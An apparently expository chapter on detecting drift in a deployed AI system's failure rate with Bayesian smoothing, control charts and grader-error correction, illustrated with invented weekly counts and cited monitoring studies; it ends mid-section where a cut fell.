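# Detecting drift in the failure rate of a deployed AI system with smoothed Bayesian monitoring

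## What is counted, and what it means for a failure rate to be stable

Smoothed Bayesian monitoring is a statistical method for tracking how often a deployed AI system fails. At regular intervals, the operator samples the system's outputs, a grader (a person or another model) marks each one as a failure or not, and a probability model uses the counts to estimate the current failure rate and forecast the next count. If new counts fit the forecast badly, the rate may have drifted. The method is called "smoothed" because the model moves each week's noisy figure partway towards what earlier weeks or related categories suggest. Most of the method is old. Bell Telephone Laboratories had a version for factory defects in the 1920s, and the Bayesian arithmetic for forecasting one count from another is older.

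### Failures, batches and rates

A failure is an output that meets a definition written down before the counting starts. For a customer-service assistant, it might be a refund amount that contradicts company policy. For a coding agent, it might be a finished task whose tests do not pass. The unit counted can be a single response, a conversation or a whole task, as long as it stays the same from week to week. The failure rate is the probability that one unit, in the traffic the system currently receives, meets the definition.

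Nobody can observe that probability directly. The operator samples and marks a batch of outputs in each period. The observed rate is the number of failures in the batch divided by the number of outputs in it. Where the two might be confused, "true rate" means the probability.

Suppose an operator samples 1,000 conversations a week for twelve weeks and gets the following counts (the numbers are invented).

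| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 17 | 21 | 19 | 22 |
| Observed rate (%) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The first eight weeks had 80 failures in 8,000 conversations, or 1.0%, and the last four had 79 in 4,000, or 1.98%. Either the true rate roughly doubled around week 9, or it stayed the same and the increase was due to chance. To decide between these, we need to know how much the failure count varies by chance when the true rate is constant.

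### How far a count moves by chance

The binomial model answers this for a fixed number of sampled uses. If each of *n* conversations fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of exactly *k* failures is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The average count is *np* and its variance is *np*(1 − *p*). With *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.01, the average is 10 failures and the standard deviation is √9.9, or about 3.15 failures, so the observed failure rate has a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points. The count would lie between 4 and 16 in roughly 96 weeks out of 100, so the observed rate could be 0.4% one week and 1.6% another even if nothing had changed. The conversations need not be equally risky. A random sample from a large, fixed mix of easy and hard conversations still gives a binomial count, with *p* as the average risk.

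Week 9 looks less alarming in this light. At a true rate of 1%, a count of 17 or more turns up in about 2.6% of weeks, and an operator who looked every week would meet at least one in three years out of four. It is the company that week 9 keeps, with 21, 19 and 22 straight after it, that is hard to put down to luck; how many such weeks should trigger an alarm is a matter for the alarm rule. (The first eight counts are, if anything, a little too tidy. Their spread is about 2 failures where chance would give 3.)

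For rare failures over an amount of use, statisticians use the Poisson model instead. It suits cases with no natural number of trials, such as an agent that runs continuously and fails now and then. If failures arrive at an average of λ per unit of use, and the system supplies *E* units, then

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda E}(\lambda E)^k}{k!},$$

and the mean and the variance both equal λ*E*. Treat the 1,000 conversations as the amount of use and the standard deviation comes to 3.16 failures against the binomial 3.15, so for rare failures the choice hardly matters. For common ones it does. At a 30% rate the binomial standard deviation is 14.5 failures and the Poisson one 17.3, because the Poisson model has no ceiling at 1,000.

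Real batches are often smaller than the invented ones, and their failure rates are noisier. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed Zara, an AI agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026. The share with a critical failure, such as a dropped session, ranged from zero to 11.1% across batches. The last batch was incomplete, with 35 recordings and no critical failures, and the firm's summary showed 0.0%. Zhang and Esposito estimated that the underlying rate two weeks earlier was 2.5%. At that rate, a batch of 35 would have no critical failures about four times in ten.

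### From a count to a forecast

A Bayesian model represents what the operator knows about the true failure rate as a probability distribution. The distribution before seeing a batch is the prior, and the distribution after seeing it is the posterior. The operator computes the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each possible rate by the probability that this rate would have produced the observed count, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. The predictive distribution gives the probability of each possible failure count in the next batch, averaged over the possible rates with each rate weighted by its posterior probability.

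Suppose, as a simplified example, that the failure rate can only be 1% or 2%, and that before week 9 the operator gives these rates probabilities of 90% and 10%. The week 9 batch then has 17 failures. By the binomial formula, that count is about six times as probable under 2% as under 1%, so the odds in favour of the lower rate fall from 9:1 to about 3:2, which gives posterior probabilities of roughly 60% and 40%. The average forecast for week 10 rises from 11 failures to 14, and the chance of another count of 17 or more is now about one in three. Working models apply the same logic to every rate between 0 and 1. *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996) records that the Italian statistician Corrado Gini derived this kind of forecast in 1911, for future births from past ones, in a study of the sex ratio.

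An operator wants to know what the failure rate is now, what count to expect next, and whether the rate has changed. The posterior describes the current rate. The predictive distribution describes the next count, and it is always more uncertain than the posterior, since even someone who knew the rate was exactly 1% could not say whether next week would bring 6 failures or 14. Detecting a change requires comparing counts with forecasts. The posterior alone is not enough, because a model that assumes a constant rate will produce a narrow posterior even if the rate changed a month ago.

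### How a rate drifts, and why

Drift is a change in the true failure rate over time. It can be sudden, as when an operator swaps the underlying model. It can be gradual, as when the documents a system consults go out of date. It can also be temporary, with the rate rising for a while and then returning to its earlier level.

Zara showed something like each of these. Its overall quality score moved in a few steps, the largest around 1 June, seven weeks after the last production release. The critical failure rate changed more slowly, rising from an estimated 2.8% in late March to a peak of 6.3% around 9 May, then falling to 2.5% by 10 August. Audio faults appeared in up to 4.8% of interviews in late May and early June and were gone by July. A straight trend line through the critical failures would have shown a mild improvement and missed the spring rise.

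Some causes of drift are changes the operator makes. On 12 April, micro1 released a new voice model, a rewritten speech component and a heavily revised prompt together. Between the two batches before the release and the two after, the quality score improved, but the critical failure rate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Zhang and Esposito warn that four batches are too few to attribute the rise to the release, but the results show that a better average score doesn't guarantee a lower failure rate.

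Other changes reach the system without the operator's knowledge. A vendor can update a model and keep serving it under the same name. Zhang and Esposito found nothing in the change log to explain the step around 1 June, and they leave open whether it came from such an update, an unlogged configuration change, or a different set of candidates. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, adds several faults that occur where a model connects to the software around it: invented tool calls, outdated search indexes, and long inputs that the system silently cuts short. The list is a good checklist, but it can't show which fault is most common because it rests on only 50 incidents, 14 of which Bajaj assembled as composites.

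Changes in how people use the system can also move the failure rate, even if the system stays the same. Suppose one kind of task fails 3% of the time and everything else fails 0.5% of the time. If that task makes up a fifth of the traffic, the overall rate is 1%. If its share grows to three fifths, the rate is 2%. Users then experience failures twice as often, but an engineer looking for a broken component will not find one. The share of Zara's interviews that were for software roles rose from 17% in March to 27% in May.

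Unlike the other sources, a change of grader moves the observed rate without changing the true rate. Two of Zara's reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 2.2 percentage points in how often they flagged a critical failure. In the invented data, that gap would outweigh everything else. The counts alone are not enough to tell a stricter grader from a worse system.

### A stable process

A process is stable when its failure rate stays constant, so that counts vary only by chance. The idea comes from manufacturing. *Quality Control Charts* (1926), a paper by the Bell Telephone Laboratories engineer Walter Shewhart, describes a product as controlled when it varies from period to period no more than chance causes would produce, where those causes act independently of time and the pattern of variation therefore stays fixed.

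Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, built this into a theory of when prediction is possible. He observed that few people would bet on the price of a stock thirty years ahead, but most would bet on the share of heads in a hundred tosses of a penny then. The tosses come from a constant system of chance causes. He found that most production lines also had causes of variation outside any constant system. He called these causes assignable, on the working assumption that an engineer could find and remove them.

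Shewhart's own example resembles an AI operator's weekly counts. For two kinds of telephone apparatus, he listed the number inspected and the number defective each month for a year. Both averaged about 1% defective. Type A had 15 defects among 498 items in May, and type B had 3 among 99 in February, so both rates were 3.0%. Two of type A's months fell outside Shewhart's limits, and none of type B's did. At the yearly averages, the May count for type A is about four standard deviations above expectation, while the February count for type B is about two above, so an observed rate that can signal a real change in a large batch may be due to chance in a small one.

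Shewhart offered cases as evidence that such limits worked, and did not claim that probability theory could prove them right. In one case, engineers took 204 measurements of a new insulating material, averaged them in groups of four, and found several averages outside the limits. They then found several causes and removed them. A second series of measurements stayed inside the limits, and considerable further work found no more causes. Shewhart was advocating the method and chose the examples himself, but they are the right kind of evidence because they test whether a signal leads to a cause.

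Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, came at stability from the forecaster's side. His idea was exchangeability: a sequence of observations is exchangeable, for a given forecaster, if its probability depends only on how many failures it contains and not on their order. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, dates the work to 1928–1930 and credits it with joining observed frequency to probability as a degree of belief. De Finetti presented it in lectures in Paris in 1935, which appeared as de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*. The theorem that now bears his name says that if a sequence of failures and non-failures is exchangeable however long it runs, the forecaster must treat it as if there were one fixed but unknown rate *p*:

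$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1 p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}\,dF(p),$$

where *k* is the number of failures among the *n* observations and the distribution *F* plays the part of the prior. So the constant rate in the Bayesian model need not be an extra physical assumption. It follows from the judgement that order carries no information.

In the invented data that judgement is hard to keep up. If the twelve weeks were exchangeable, every ordering of the counts would be equally probable, and the four highest would fall in the last four weeks only once in 495 orderings. (The figure flatters the case a little, since one notices the pattern first and computes its probability afterwards.)

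It also shows that past counts inform a forecast to the extent that the process that produced them is still running. If we treat the twelve weeks as exchangeable, we can pool them into 159 failures in 12,000 conversations, a rate of 1.33%, which gives a forecast of about 13 failures for week 13. No recent week has had a count close to that. If the rate stepped up to 2% in week 9, the forecast should be about 20, and including the first eight weeks makes it too low.

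A drift monitor starts from stability as the hypothesis to refute, because a stable process gives a definite probability for every possible count. The hypothesis that the rate has changed gives none until someone specifies by how much and when. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) describes control charts as triggers that fire when results would be unusual for a stable process, and contrasts them with a rule that also weighs the consequences of acting or waiting. Under either rule, a count outside the limits is better evidence of change than a count inside them is of stability. As Shewhart pointed out, a constant rate will occasionally produce a count outside any useful limits. But a count inside them proves little, since a true rate of 1.3% would still give between 4 and 16 failures in about five weeks out of six.

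The fit assumes a constant rate, independent failures, an unchanged mix of use, and graders who mark as they did before. When it breaks down, at least one of these assumptions has failed, and finding out which takes separate tests. The test for a change in grading depends heavily on how the operator collected the counts.

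## Collecting failure counts that can be compared over time

Two weekly counts are comparable when only the system, its traffic and chance can differ between them. The operator has to keep everything else constant and decide most of it before the first batch.

### Fixing the definition, the unit and the sample

The failure definition should be specific enough that two graders who have never discussed it would mark the same outputs as failures. It helps to refer to something a grader can look up. For example, "The refund amount contradicts the policy in force on the day of the conversation" can stay in use for years, whereas graders will apply "The answer is unhelpful" more strictly as they get used to better answers.

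The wording of a failure definition can change the measured failure rate more than the drift the operator is looking for. Nesen, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a monitoring system at the American retailer Target, where a language model scores product recommendations from 1 to 10 and low scores raise alerts. Experts reviewed 116 of these alerts and counted 65 (56%) as real problems under a strict definition of a mismatched product, but 98 (84%) when the test was whether the case deserved a closer look.

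The operator next chooses the unit to count, such as a response or a conversation, which also sets the denominator. If each response has a 0.1% chance of failing and a conversation has ten responses, about 1% of conversations contain a failure. If conversations become twice as long, about 2% do, even though the rate per response is unchanged. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) counted recurring patterns of failure in one batch of conversations with a food-ordering agent and individual defects in another, so they had to report the results separately. The operator also needs a rule for outputs that nobody can grade, such as a transcript that breaks off. Excluding broken transcripts makes the measured failure rate too low if they fail more often than complete ones.

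Every unit in the week's traffic should have the same chance of selection. The first 1,000 conversations on Monday morning, for example, represent only that morning's traffic. MOSS uses unequal chances by design. It picks products in proportion to their traffic, with a minimum weight so that rarely viewed ones still appear, and Nesen and colleagues warn that the resulting averages describe the weighted sample, not the catalogue. An operator who recorded the selection probabilities can undo the weighting by counting each output in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, but the weighted count no longer follows the binomial formula.

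The grader's instructions, model version and settings also need to stay fixed. At Target, the MOSS team rewrote its grader's response format and scoring instructions but left the task descriptions unchanged. On a human-marked benchmark of about 420 recommendations, the share flagged fell from 24.1% to 20.3%. The team also tried the new instructions on GPT-5, whose ability to rank bad recommendations below good ones fell from 0.836 to 0.528, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

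The operator should log and date every change to the model, prompt, tools, search index and grader, and release changes one at a time where possible. In April, micro1 changed three parts of its interviewing agent on the same day, so it could not separate their effects.

### What complaints, flags and test sets miss

Random sampling requires a lot of reading when failures are rare. At a 1% failure rate, a grader reads about 100 conversations for each failure found. Graders can find failures faster using other sources, but none of those sources gives the failure rate.

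User complaints depend on how many failures users notice and bother to report. A customer who is confidently told the wrong refund amount may never complain, and a more prominent "report" button could double complaints even if the failure rate stayed the same. Public incident reports have the same weakness on a larger scale. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, sorted 6,639 reported incidents into 20 categories of security risk and concluded that the record under-detects some categories far more than others. For three categories, they relied on an expert vote instead of the incident data. Complaints are still worth reading because they can reveal kinds of failure that the definition doesn't cover.

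A count of flagged outputs can miss nearly all failures. In one batch of 100 conversations, the ordering agent's automatic gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate tripped only when the agent hung or broke a hard-coded check, and it never read the scores of the language model that judged quality. That model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of those notes reached the gate. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate tripped 121 times, always because the agent had returned no response, so a weekly chart of those flags would have tracked only hangs. Zhang and colleagues studied their own company's product on generated conversations, so the 0% flag rate is specific to their setup, but any filter counts only the failures its designers thought of.

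Checking flagged items by hand does not show how many failures the judge missed. At Target, experts confirmed 94 of 113 flagged promotional offers as real problems, but this check did not cover the unflagged offers. On the recommendation benchmark, where people had marked every item, the deployed judge caught only 58% of the bad ones.

Running a fixed test set every day is the best way to catch a vendor's unannounced model update, because the mix of prompts cannot shift. It misses whatever the prompts leave out, such as a new kind of task or longer conversations. Its counts also vary less than the binomial model predicts. In an extreme case, 10 of 1,000 prompts always fail and the other 990 never do. The count is then 10 every day, whereas the count from a fresh random sample would have a standard deviation of 3.15. Alarm limits from the binomial formula would be far too wide, so comparing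 results prompt by prompt is better. An operator who can run both should use a fixed set alongside the random sample and never pool their counts.

### How grader error moves the count

Even a perfect sample passes through a grader who makes mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader marks as failures. Specificity is the share of good outputs that the grader passes. Writing *p* for the true rate, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity, the observed rate is on average

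$$q = p\,s + (1-p)(1-c).$$

If the true failure rate is 1% and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, then in 1,000 conversations it catches 9 of the 10 failures and wrongly marks about 5 of the 990 good conversations as failures. The observed rate is about 1.4%. If specificity falls to 98.5%, the false marks rise to about 15 and the observed rate to about 2.4%, even though the system hasn't changed. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% has a much smaller effect, lowering the count by one failure per 1,000 conversations. Specificity matters more when failures are rare because it applies to the good conversations, which are nearly all of them.

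A one-percentage-point drop in the grader's specificity is enough to explain the whole rise in the invented data. If the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, the observed failure rate of 1.0% in the first eight weeks implies a true rate of 0.56%. If its specificity fell to 98.5% in week 9 while its sensitivity stayed the same, the observed rate of 1.98% in the last four weeks implies a true rate of 0.54%, so the system would have been stable throughout.

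### Correcting for grader error

The working backwards uses a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave for disease screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Solving the equation above for *p* gives

$$\hat p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model graders and adds a confidence interval. In practice, *s* and *c* come from a validation set of outputs that both people and the grader have marked.

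According to *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020), the formula's two main faults are that it often yields negative rates and that it treats the error rates as known. The corrected rate is negative whenever the observed failure rate is lower than the rate at which the grader marks successes as failures. With a specificity of 99%, the 7 failures of week 6 give a corrected rate of −0.3%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates fell below zero on a film dataset where specificity was estimated from only three human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 had a specificity of 91 in 94, or 96.8%, as a grader, so the correction there sets any observed rate below 3.2% to zero. Although that is a respectable grader, using it would give a corrected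 rate of zero for all twelve weeks of the invented data.

As for the uncertainty, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

$$\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{s(1-s)\,p^2}{m}+\frac{c(1-c)(1-p)^2}{r}\right],$$

where *n* is the size of the batch, *m* the number of known failures in the validation set and *r* the number of known good outputs. For rare failures the middle term almost vanishes and the last one does not. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, or 5.3%. The correction brought this down to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the specificity came from 32 people.

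A Bayesian model deals with both faults. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, treat the true rate and the two error rates as three unknowns between 0 and 1, which rules out negative answers, and fit them together:

$$x \sim \text{Binomial}(n, q),\qquad x_s \sim \text{Binomial}(m, s),\qquad x_c \sim \text{Binomial}(r, c).$$

Here *x* is the number of outputs in the batch marked as failures, *x<sub>s</sub>* is the number of known failures that the grader caught, and *x<sub>c</sub>* is the number of known good outputs that it passed. Each unknown parameter gets a prior, and the posterior for *p* then includes the uncertainty about the grader's accuracy.

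Gelman and Carpenter used a Bayesian analysis that allowed for test error to re-examine a disputed survey from April 2020, in which 50 of 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, tested positive for coronavirus antibodies. The original analysis had put the share infected at between 2.5% and 4.2%. In earlier trials, the test had given two false positives among 401 people known to be negative, so the false-positive rate could have been high enough to account for all 50 results. The Bayesian interval for the share infected ran from 0 to 1.8%.

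An operator who checks 400 good outputs and finds two false marks is in nearly the same position. The 95% interval for the rate of false marks runs from about 0.15% to 1.8%, which includes both the 0.5% and the 1.5% from the example above. So a check of that size cannot distinguish the grader that leaves the count unchanged from the one that nearly doubles it.

Constant error rates matter little for detecting drift, though. If *s* and *c* are constant, even at unknown values, a change in the true rate moves the observed rate by that change times (*s* + *c* − 1). The operator can therefore monitor uncorrected counts and apply the correction only when reporting the level. However, an unnoticed change in *s* or *c* would make the monitor unreliable.

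A grader's error rates can change even when the grader stays the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade other models' answers to exam questions and computed *s* + *c* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 12B. In Fiedler's simulations, correcting one model's results with error rates measured on another could make a comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. An operator who replaces the underlying model should therefore measure the grader's error rates again on the new model's outputs. Gelman and Carpenter's model can let error rates vary between settings, but it needs data from several settings. With only three studies of sensitivity and weak priors, the upper end of its interval for the antibody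 survey was 16%.

### Keeping the grader comparable

Since correction is so fragile, it is better to catch a change in the grader directly. One safeguard is to have the old and new graders mark the same batches for a few weeks before a new reviewer or judge model takes over. Human reviewers can also permanently share part of every batch, so that one who is stricter than the others, as Zara was, stands out. The operator should compare which outputs each grader flagged, not how often they agree, because two graders who each flag 1% of outputs, and never the same ones, still agree on 98%.

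When the overlap comes too late, the operator can re-mark stored outputs instead. The operator keeps each batch with its full context and original marks, and runs every new grader version over it. This takes fewer outputs and much less human marking than checking each version on fresh outputs. Suppose the new version wrongly flags ten more good outputs per thousand and otherwise agrees with the old one. Re-marking 1,000 stored outputs then turns about ten passes into failures and no failures into passes. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this one-sided would occur about once in 500 times. Someone then reads the ten outputs and decides which version was right. With separate fresh samples, people would have to mark roughly 1,500 good outputs under each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the same change. Judge models can mark the same output differently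 on different runs, so it helps to run the old version twice first and see how many marks change.

Neither comparison can catch an error that both versions share, and for that the operator needs people to mark a random subsample of each batch. They should do so blind. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which pulls people towards it, whereas Lambros and Wilson's reviewer recorded a judgement before seeing any model's vote. The subsample has to include outputs that the grader passed, and here the numbers are discouraging. With a 1% failure rate and 90% sensitivity, about one missed failure hides among 986 passed conversations, and a person who reads 200 of them has less than a one in five chance of finding it. Operators can pool several months of checks, or slip in known failures from the past, though these may be easier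 to spot than new ones. (Prediction-powered methods combine the human marks with the grader's in a single estimate.)

All of this assumes that the operator knows when the grader has changed, but a vendor may update a judge model without notice. Nesen and colleagues built a check for such changes into MOSS. Every four hours, it records the judge's identity, the average and median score, the share of recommendations that triggered an alert, and the number scored, separately for each type of recommendation. It compares the latest run with the previous 7 days and warns if the average score has dropped by 1.5 points or the alert rate has risen by 15 percentage points. To catch slower declines, it also compares the last 7 days with the last 30, and warns at 1 point or 10 percentage points. It also raises an alert if the average score suddenly rises by 2 points, because they reason that a stable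 system rarely improves overnight and a data fault is more likely. Nesen and colleagues intend these checks to complement periodic re-scoring of a fixed set, which can reveal a change in the judge even when production scores look normal.

The fixed set is more convincing than the production history, where a warning could come from a change in either the judge or the system it judges. The thresholds are also wide. When the team rewrote the judge's instructions, the benchmark alert rate fell by 3.8 points, and a shift of that size and direction in production would not trigger either alert-rate check. A 15-point rise is conceivable for MOSS, which flagged 28% of recommendations in a typical run, but a system that fails 1% of the time would have to start failing 16% of the time to show the same rise. Nesen and colleagues chose the thresholds by judgement and leave the detection delay and the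 false-alert rate for future work.

### Signals that need no failure labels

Marking outputs takes most of the effort, so a signal that came from the outputs themselves would be appealing. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose one for classifiers, called D3M. It uses disagreement between slightly different versions of a model, which should give different answers on inputs the model is poorly equipped to handle.

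D3M works in three stages. In training, the classifier learns a probability distribution over its final-layer outputs, from which one can draw many alternative sets of predictions. In calibration, the monitor takes repeated batches of familiar inputs, measures how often each alternative disagrees with the classifier's normal predictions, and records the highest disagreement rate for each batch. These recorded rates form a reference distribution for normal conditions. In deployment, the monitor computes the same maximum for incoming inputs and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, the 90th percentile of the reference distribution.

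D3M's detection rate depends heavily on the data. On tissue images from new hospitals, it detected the deterioration 89% of the time from 10 images and 99% from 50. On heart-disease records, it did so 38% of the time from 10 patients, 25% from 20 and 69% from 50. More data should not make detection worse, and the drop at 20 patients reflects noise between training runs, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. On hospital admissions after 2017, where the classifier's accuracy barely changed, D3M raised few false alarms. It flagged the real decline when they trained the classifier on adults under 53 and then gave it older patients.

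D3M is a reasonable early warning for an operator who owns the classifier. It raises an alarm but does not estimate the failure rate, and it needs access to the model's final layer, which a company renting a language model does not have. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on classifiers with a fixed list of answers, and its guarantees hold only under assumptions about how the data shift. It also depends on the model's predictions becoming less certain when the model is failing.

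A language model can fail while becoming more consistent. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) ran 100-turn conversations in which a model had to keep track of a budget, a stock of goods or something similar, with an exact right answer at every turn. Şenol ran the same 30 conversations on each of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B), once with the full history and once with a verified summary in its place. With the full history, accuracy fell from roughly 0.6 at the start to roughly 0.1 after turn 20, even when the questions got no harder. With the summary, accuracy stayed between 0.65 and 0.71 over those later turns.

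Şenol then looked for this collapse in signals that can be measured without knowing the correct answers. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08 over the conversation, while the similarity between repeated replies to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The coherence of the reasoning fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. Agreement between repeated answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, mostly after accuracy had already fallen. A model that has the wrong stock figure can still reason from it coherently and give consistent answers.

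Five standard change detectors, applied to these signals and to accuracy itself, gave no reliable early warning in any of the models. This was partly because the monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, and the collapse was over by turn 20, so there was never a normal period to use as a baseline. Şenol reports that in a later audit without this delay, the label-free signals still caught few of the planned increases in difficulty, usually after accuracy had already triggered an alarm. The models are also weak by 2026 standards, and the tasks are narrow. These results do not rule out a better signal, and Şenol lists some untested ones, such as asking the same question again without the history and comparing the answers.

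One conversation is also too little data. If accuracy starts at 0.8, a single check on the average of 20 turns can reliably detect only a drop of about 0.24 or more. Averaging six conversations at the same turn lowers that threshold to 0.10, and averaging 18 lowers it to 0.05. Şenol pooled the summary conversations in groups of six and ran a detector on their true accuracy. It detected all three kinds of planned change in both models held back for validation. It also raised a false alarm in one of the four pooled streams where nothing had changed, though four streams are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. A weekly random sample pools many conversations from the start, but this detector would still need labels showing which answers were wrong.

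## Smoothing a count with a prior

In the invented data, the observed failure rate averaged 1.0% over five weeks, then was 0.7% in week 6 and 1.3% in week 7. A better estimate for either of the last two weeks lies between that week's observed rate and the earlier average, at a point determined by the prior. An operator who took the two weekly rates at face value would conclude that the system had become almost twice as bad in seven days.

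### The beta-binomial update

The usual prior for a failure rate *p* is the beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a density proportional to *p*<sup>*a*−1</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*b*−1</sup> and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and for a given mean it gets narrower as *a* + *b* grows. If the operator then finds *k* failures in *n* conversations, the binomial probability of that count is proportional to *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>. Multiplying the two gives

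$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}\times p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}=p^{a+k-1}(1-p)^{b+n-k-1},$$

which is the form of another beta distribution, Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). The whole update consists of adding the failures to *a* and the successes to *b*. Statisticians call a prior with this convenient property conjugate. The prior acts like a record of *a* earlier failures and *b* earlier successes, so it weighs as much as *a* + *b* conversations.

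The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate:

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}=\frac{a+b}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}+\frac{n}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}.$$

A Beta(10, 990) prior has a mean of 1% and the same weight as one weekly batch, so the posterior mean falls halfway between 1% and the observed rate. This gives 0.85% for week 6 and 1.15% for week 7. It also lowers week 9's rate from 1.7% to 1.35%, which may be a mistake, because smoothing shrinks real changes in the same proportion as noise. If the true rate had doubled to 2%, a batch with the expected 20 failures would still give a posterior mean of only 1.5%.

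With a lighter prior, the estimate depends more on the data. If the prior is Beta(½, ½), the 80 failures in the first 8,000 conversations give a Beta(80.5, 7920.5) posterior. Its mean is 1.01% and its standard deviation is 0.11 percentage points, and 95% of its probability lies between 0.80% and 1.24%.

For rare failures over an amount of use, the Poisson model has its own conjugate prior, the gamma distribution. A gamma prior for the failure rate λ has a density proportional to λ<sup>α−1</sup>*e*<sup>−βλ</sup> and a mean of α/β. The Poisson probability of *k* failures in *E* units of use is proportional to λ<sup>*k*</sup>*e*<sup>−λ*E*</sup>, so the posterior is again a gamma distribution, with α + *k* in place of α and β + *E* in place of β. Its mean is

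$$\frac{\alpha+k}{\beta+E}.$$

The shape α acts like a number of earlier failures, and β acts like an amount of earlier use. Statisticians call β the rate, which is confusing here because β is not the failure rate.

### When the prior decides the answer

An operator with no earlier evidence usually picks one of two weak priors. Laplace smoothing starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and estimates the failure rate as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Jeffreys smoothing starts from Beta(½, ½) and gives (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1).

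Laplace and Jeffreys smoothing both keep the estimate above zero. If a batch contains no failures, the observed rate is 0, and an operator who used that as the forecast would treat a future failure as impossible. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave and scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it had given to the observed count. A single failure after a forecast of zero would therefore have received an infinite penalty. The paper used Jeffreys smoothing throughout because it adds half as much to the counts as Laplace smoothing.

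The table gives the estimated failure rate, per 100,000 conversations, after a batch with no failures. The third prior is informative, with a mean of 10 per 100,000 and the same weight as 27,000 observed conversations.

| Prior | 0 failures in 100 | 0 failures in 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, Beta(1, 1) | 980 | 3.3 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 495 | 1.7 |
| Informative, gamma(2.7, 27,000) | 10.0 | 4.7 |

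After 100 conversations, the estimates differ by a factor of nearly 100, so the choice of prior determines the answer. The difference shrinks to less than a factor of three after 30,000 conversations. The estimate from the informative prior barely changes after the first 100, because that prior carries the weight of 27,000 conversations, but it falls by about half after 30,000.

When a batch has no failures, the numerator comes entirely from the prior, so Laplace gives about twice the Jeffreys estimate however large the batch is. As failures accumulate, the two estimates soon become close. For the first eight weeks of the invented data, both are 1.01%. To judge whether a light prior matters, an operator should therefore compare *a* with the number of failures, not *a* + *b* with the number of conversations.

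A factor of two in a tiny rate seldom changes a decision, but it can when the estimate feeds into a larger calculation. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative example from BMW's work on self-driving cars. Three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, and the car fails to brake if at least two of them miss. The estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, as in Laplace smoothing. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake in 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Jeffreys smoothing would lower that figure to about 0.6, and using the raw rates, with a zero for the first sensor, would lower it to 0.2.

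### Turning a pre-release forecast into a prior

A new system has no failure history, but its developer may have a forecast of its failure rate. Williams and colleagues made such forecasts by removing identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations and having the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader then counted the failures of each kind. The actual rates after release were generally within a factor of two to five of the forecasts.

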